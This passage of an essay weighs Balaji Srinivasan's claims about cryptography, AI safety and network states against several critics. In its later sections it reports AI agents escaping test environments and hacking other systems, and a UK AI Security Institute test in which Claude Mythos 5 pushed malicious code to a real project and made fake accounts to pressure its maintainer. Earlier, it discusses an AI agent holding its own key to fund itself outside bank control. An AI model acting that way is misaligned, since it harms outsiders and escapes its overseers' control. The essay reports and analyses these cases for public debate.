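The owner of the key may be an easier target than the computer. Srinivasan said that an AI cannot simply "hypnotize" people, because they have to take part by typing things into it. He granted that an AI would be very convincing if it appeared as Jesus or Lee Kuan Yew, spoke a person's language and knew the history of their culture. Later research suggests that AI can be very persuasive without such a persona. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate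 champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found a limit to AI persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published that November. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy moved opinion by the equivalent of only one percentage point over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Neither study tested whether people would hand over a private key, and people may guard their savings more carefully than their opinions. The donations are the closest comparison, since those people gave money.

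Cryptography can provide a partial defense by requiring several people to sign a payment. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of fooling any one key holder. If a payment needs three signatures out of five, and the holders decide independently, the AI's chance of getting it approved falls to just under 1%. The protection is weaker if all five holders use the same compromised app or believe the same fake emergency.

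The same reasoning applies to Srinivasan's proposal for drones. If thousands of owners each hold their own key, an AI that steals one key gets only that owner's drones. That would slow down an AI trying to build an army. But a flaw in the drones' shared software could let an attacker bypass every key at once. Manufacturers also need a way to update their machines, so a whole fleet may trust one company's signature. Srinivasan's off switch has the same weakness, since whoever stole the key for signing updates could send their own update to a billion devices. The keys also wouldn't stop an owner from using their own drones to hurt people.

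Some dangers don't require AI to break cryptography. Labenz, who argued with Srinivasan directly, did not dispute the cryptography, but he feared that AI systems could push people out of the economy. They could do so using keys that the owners had given them willingly. Buterin has spent his career on blockchains and counts cryptography among the technologies that favor defense, but he argues in *My techno-optimism* that AI is fundamentally different from other technology and calls for unusual care.

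### When the AI has a key of its own

Crypto may also remove a restraint on AI. A bank checks its customers' identities and can freeze their accounts. A blockchain checks only for a valid signature, and a program can generate its own private key. An AI agent could therefore earn, hold and spend money without a bank, and the same cryptography that stops it from taking other people's coins would stop others from taking its own. It could use the money to rent computers or hire people.

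Investigators can still follow the agent's payments because most blockchains are public, and an exchange can refuse to turn the coins into ordinary money. Srinivasan also hopes that blockchains will provide "the kind of laws that can bind AIs" across borders. A program on a blockchain could, for example, cap what an agent spends in a day. But the cap would apply only to money that somebody had chosen to put under the program's control, and an agent with its own key could keep other money elsewhere.

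Srinivasan's proposal to counter fakes with signed records is a better use of cryptography. A newspaper that signed its photographs would make it much harder for an AI to publish fakes in the paper's name. The signature would not show that a photograph was genuine, since the paper could sign a fake by mistake. An AI with its own key could also sign anything, so readers would still have to decide whose keys to trust.

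In the interview, he and Labenz also discussed zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, a hospital could prove that a statistic about its patients' genomes was correct without disclosing anyone's DNA. An AI company could prove that it had run the model it promised to run while keeping the weights secret. Srinivasan said that such proofs still took a lot of computing, though he expected them to need less in the future. They could help outsiders check whether AI companies ran the models they promised, but someone would still have to find out whether those models were safe.

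## Does escaping state control serve the public or a wealthy few?

Srinivasan thinks governments, the obvious candidates for checking whether AI models are safe, are unfit to do so, and he wants people to be able to escape their authority. His political critics answer that this would mainly benefit people who are already rich. Both could be right, since a government can oversee AI poorly even if the proposed replacement is worse.

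### Srinivasan's case against government oversight

His first piece of evidence is COVID-19. He told Cognitive Revolution that a jump in the virus's genetic sequence looked like a possible sign of engineering, and that nobody in government had lost a job over it. The virus's origin is still disputed, and many virologists think it reached people from animals sold at a market in Wuhan. Srinivasan called the laboratory origin "a reasonable hypothesis", but at other points spoke as if it were established.

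His second example is nuclear power, where American rules require operators to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Srinivasan argues that this lets regulators keep adding safety requirements until nuclear power costs as much as other kinds of energy, which leaves no reason to build it.

If the virus did leak from a laboratory, governments controlled dangerous research too loosely, whereas he complains that they controlled reactors too tightly. We can't tell from either example which mistake to expect with AI, and the first is a reason for stricter control of dangerous research, whoever does it. He also leaves out government successes. The US Navy has run submarines on nuclear reactors since the 1950s and says it has never had a reactor accident. He credits the private sector with the COVID vaccines, but the US government paid for much of Moderna's work and ordered hundreds of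 millions of doses from several companies before regulators had approved any.

The third argument is about debt. Srinivasan said that asking Washington to regulate AI was like asking the Soviet Union in 1989 to regulate the internet, because interest payments would soon cripple the US government. He had already lost a bet on a similar prediction. In *The Tech Barons have a blueprint drawn in crayon*, the internet politics scholar David Karpf recalls that in March 2023 Srinivasan bet a million dollars that hyperinflation was close and that bitcoin would reach $1 million within three months. The debt may still be harmful, but a government can evidently carry a lot of it and go on enforcing laws. In The Network State Podcast's *The Engineering State vs The Lawyerly State with Dan Wang*, Srinivasan still called himself "much more of a bear perhaps on the US" than his guest, who had written a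 book about China's industrial rise.

Finally, he argues that a country's laws stop at its borders, because enforcing them takes people with guns and other countries have their own armed enforcers. He expected American regulators to end up with "more power over fewer people".

Labenz used the analogy of sending a virus laboratory to every home to argue that a bad government option does not make universal access good. Srinivasan replied, as an investor, that ten founders may pitch a social network in the same words, but only one of them is running Facebook. He said a promise to protect people from AI is also just words until somebody competent carries it out, and he did not think the current American government could.

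That is a fair answer to anyone who trusts a regulator because of its stated aims. But it turns his objection into a claim about particular institutions, which can improve or get worse. It also applies to network states, which have no record of overseeing AI.

### What governments could and could not do in 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. American companies that want European customers also have to comply.

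These powers are still largely untested. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law. A group that posts a model's weights anonymously also has no turnover on which to base a fine and no sales to block.

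The UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's models on simulated networks show that a government body can have the skill to examine the strongest AI. But another of its tests is the sort of thing Srinivasan worries about. In July 2026, during a test in which the institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Srinivasan had said of governments and pandemics that "by studying it, they created it", and here a government body studying a dangerous ability let it reach an outsider. The institute says no harm resulted. It also replayed the scenario to find out what had gone wrong and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which is the kind of accountability he says governments never show.

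His point about borders has held up best. In November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and effective. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. US limits on American developers will do little to restrict the use of models that American businesses can download from China.

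Washington still has some control over the users. The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. The report also fits poorly with Srinivasan's division of the world into three spheres. He associated open-source AI with the decentralized sphere, but these models come from China, the most centralized of the three. A company that downloads one can run it without anyone's permission, but it depends on a Chinese developer for the next version.

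### Who would govern a network state?

The broadest political charge comes from Gil Durán, a journalist who, according to Depth Perception, once ran communications for Democrats including Dianne Feinstein and Kamala Harris. Simon & Schuster, which published his book *The Nerd Reich* in August 2026, says the book describes a decades-long campaign "to replace elected governments with corporate rule" and names Srinivasan among the campaign's "modern apostles". Durán also writes, in a passage quoted in Tanguay's review of the book, that cryptocurrencies "are designed to challenge government authority by competing with it".

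In episode 1 of Durán's *The Nerd Reich* podcast, the sociologist Brooke Harrington said that a modern state depends on two monopolies, one on the legitimate use of force and the other on issuing money. She described crypto as an attempt to take away the state's monopoly on money.

Srinivasan would accept much of this description, since he wants blockchains to take over some of the state's work. He and Durán disagree about what would replace the state. In another podcast episode, *You Don't Need Democracy If You Don't Have People*, Durán says that people like Srinivasan and the investor Peter Thiel essentially believe "China got it right" by combining capitalism with authoritarian rule. That oversimplifies the view of Srinivasan, who admires how fast China builds but told Labenz that its centralized AI would be "really dangerous". Durán's complaint about AI is that it gives billionaires more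 power. This objection is to who owns the technology, and applies to closed models at least as much as to open ones.

Whether a network state would be undemocratic depends on its rules. Divya Siddarth, who runs the Collective Intelligence Project, examined them with the economist Glen Weyl and Anne-Marie Slaughter, head of the think tank New America. According to Siddarth, Weyl and Slaughter, in *We need network societies, not network states*, joining works like this:

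1. A founder builds the community around "One Commandment", a single moral rule. One of Srinivasan's examples is "keto kosher", a society that bans sugar.
2. A new member signs a "social smart contract" with a private key and puts digital assets, or digital titles to physical ones, in escrow.
3. The founder and the engineers get "root access" to an administrative system, through which law enforcement can "flip digital switches".

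The founder could therefore seize the assets of anyone who broke the commandment, as the founder interpreted it. Srinivasan's safeguard is that members can leave. He contrasts "51% democracy", in which nearly half the voters may have to live under rules they opposed, with a "100% democracy" of people who have all chosen the same rules. Siddarth and colleagues object that Srinivasan insists on an absolute right to leave existing states, but his new state would control the property of anyone who wanted to leave it. A member with a home and savings in escrow could lose both by leaving after a quarrel with the founder.

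A better contract might fix this by returning a departing member's assets automatically or requiring independent judges to approve any seizure. But the network state would then have courts and limits on executive power, which make ordinary states slow.

Srinivasan's own complaint about COVID was that nobody got fired. By that standard, members of a network state need some way to remove a founder, and the right to leave doesn't give them one. It protects outsiders even less. Another of his examples is a society that rejects the US Food and Drug Administration and lets members develop and take any biological product. If such a society used AI to design a microbe that then escaped, most of the victims would live elsewhere. Because they weren't members, they couldn't vote the founder out or protect themselves by leaving, so they would need their own governments to act.

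Karpf argues that Srinivasan hasn't thought the plan through. He asks who would run the fire department, fix the plumbing and deliver packages, and whether the people doing the manual work would have rights. He says Srinivasan confuses membership with citizenship, since a club can choose whom it serves but a state has responsibilities to all its citizens. He argues that in practice the plan would let wealthy people opt out of taxes and laws while staying where they are.

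In his review, Karpf draws attention to a passage near the end of the book where Srinivasan says the network state depends on a world in which doors, farms, drones and walking robots can all be "controlled from a single computer". Karpf makes no argument about AI safety, but the passage matters for it because it undercuts Srinivasan's later reassurance to Labenz that private keys would split control of robots among many owners. A network state would bring that control back together, at least within its own territory, and an intruder who got into the founder's system could take control of everything connected to it.

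Siddarth and colleagues are more sympathetic to the premise, agreeing that nation-states are awkward at handling problems that cross borders, including AI. Their alternative, "network societies", keeps people in several overlapping communities and tries to give them more say in each. They propose using language models to help very large groups reach agreement, building on work in Taiwan and Estonia. They also propose funding public goods with money from governments, philanthropists and investors. Theirs is the most hopeful of these criticisms because it treats AI as a tool for democracy. But helping people agree on a rule does not enforce it, and their proposal would have as much trouble as any government dealing with someone who ignored the agreement and released a dangerous model.

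### What exit has meant in practice

In October 2025 the writer Sam Venis traveled to Singapore for Srinivasan's annual Network State Conference. His *No Country for Tech Bros* (2026) reports that the event page advertised more than 8,000 attendees and the movement's "billion dollar funds" and "billion dollar coins". The speakers included Buterin, who doubts that polytheistic AI would be stable. The conference was open to anyone with a ticket and streamed online, but Venis was refused a visit to the Network School, across the border in Malaysia. A contact who led a group there had warned him that Srinivasan was unlikely to trust an outside journalist.

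Venis also found that people who want to escape state control were asking the US government for favors. Supporters were drafting proposals for "Freedom Cities", special economic zones on American federal land, and flying to Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida estate, in chartered jets. The head of growth at Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone in Honduras that Thiel has backed, told Venis that they hoped to have legislation drafted by the end of the year. Venis suggests that the Trump administration supported a candidate in Honduras's election partly to protect the zone. Seeking government support is consistent with the movement's plan for network states to win recognition from existing governments, but it benefits people who can afford to get a president's attention.

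The historian Quinn Slobodian, who studies special economic zones, is struck by how little the startup cities have achieved. He told Durán that the world already has more than 6,000 such zones, so a business looking for light regulation has many alternatives to Próspera. He thinks the more important zones are enormous data centers, such as those being built in Arizona, New Mexico and Tennessee. They need only a few engineers to run, and he said that "once you've eliminated humans, then you've really eliminated the problem of democracy altogether."

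Of these critics, Slobodian connects exit to AI most directly, and his point is close to Labenz's fear of an economy that no longer needs people. But his example, a data center in Tennessee, has neighbors, uses the local grid and is subject to American courts. A government could tax or close it far more easily than it could recall a downloaded model. The example is better evidence that AI's owners can become very powerful without leaving any country, which makes democratic control of existing states more important.

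### Cheap phones and crypto billionaires

Srinivasan openly gives the rich a role in his plans. He forecast that crypto would produce a third to a half of the world's billionaires, called their money "the unlocked pool of capital," and counted on it to strengthen the decentralized sphere. He likes their independence from governments, but his critics object to it because nobody would have elected these billionaires.

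But he also says that AI will do most for people with much less. He told Labenz that American lawyers and doctors are overpriced compared with what "an Indian could do with an Android phone", and he said the same of people in South America, the Middle East and the Midwest. He argued that AI lets these people do far more, and that they will work for much less money.

This is persuasive for medicine. A villager who has no doctor gains a lot from good advice that costs a few cents, and an expensive doctor's patients gain a lot if she has to lower her prices. The claim about jobs is weaker. An AI that helps a worker in Lagos do a New York lawyer's paperwork may soon do it without the worker, and then the savings go to the client and the AI's owner.

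In either case, the person with the phone needs cheap AI. A network state adds little to that, and joining one requires property. Siddarth and colleagues put the potential membership at no more than 1% of the world's population, after leaving out people who couldn't afford to join and people whose religion, family or country matters more to them, but they don't show how they reached that number. Srinivasan's best precedent for helping the poor is India's generic drug industry. It is a good argument against letting rich countries control AI for everyone, but the industry itself came from state action, when an elected government changed India's patent law.

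### Arguments about motives

Much of this dispute is about motives. *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'* (Mosley, 2026) summarizes Durán's argument that a small circle of billionaires and investors think they should govern in place of democracy. Srinivasan's career at Coinbase and a16z gives him a stake in crypto's success. That stake and the million-dollar bet are both good reasons to check his forecasts, but having a stake doesn't show that a particular forecast is wrong.

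Srinivasan answers the press in the same way. His book compares journalists to the "Stasi", the East German secret police. On an a16z podcast, he attributed hostile coverage of technology to the collapse of the media's business models (Srinivasan and Torenberg, 2025). In May 2026 he debated the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, with whom he had publicly clashed before (*Balaji and Taylor Lorenz on AI and Media*, 2026). They discussed whether cryptographic verification and "webs of trust" could replace older ways of establishing the truth, and how that would affect journalism, privacy and public accountability. Going by a16z's descriptions, neither conversation addresses the charge that network states would replace democracy.

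Durán has used this kind of argument too. When The Bulwark, an American political website, gave his book *The Nerd Reich* a negative review, he pointed to the reviewer's affiliation. Readers may want to know that, but a reviewer with an interest in the subject can still be right. A friendlier review excerpted on Book Marks also found "not a lot of original reporting", though it praised how Durán brought together other people's work. Srinivasan's supporters could likewise bring up Durán's work for Harris, whom Srinivasan named when he mocked the idea of politicians regulating a superintelligence.

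The objection about accountability applies even if a founder with root access is honest and generous. Members would still need a way to appeal mistakes, and outsiders would need a way to learn about dangers. Srinivasan's signed records would partly help, because they could show who gave an order and when. But as Karpf points out, a blockchain contains only what people choose to put on it. Finding out the rest requires someone with a right to investigate, such as a court, an inspector or a reporter.
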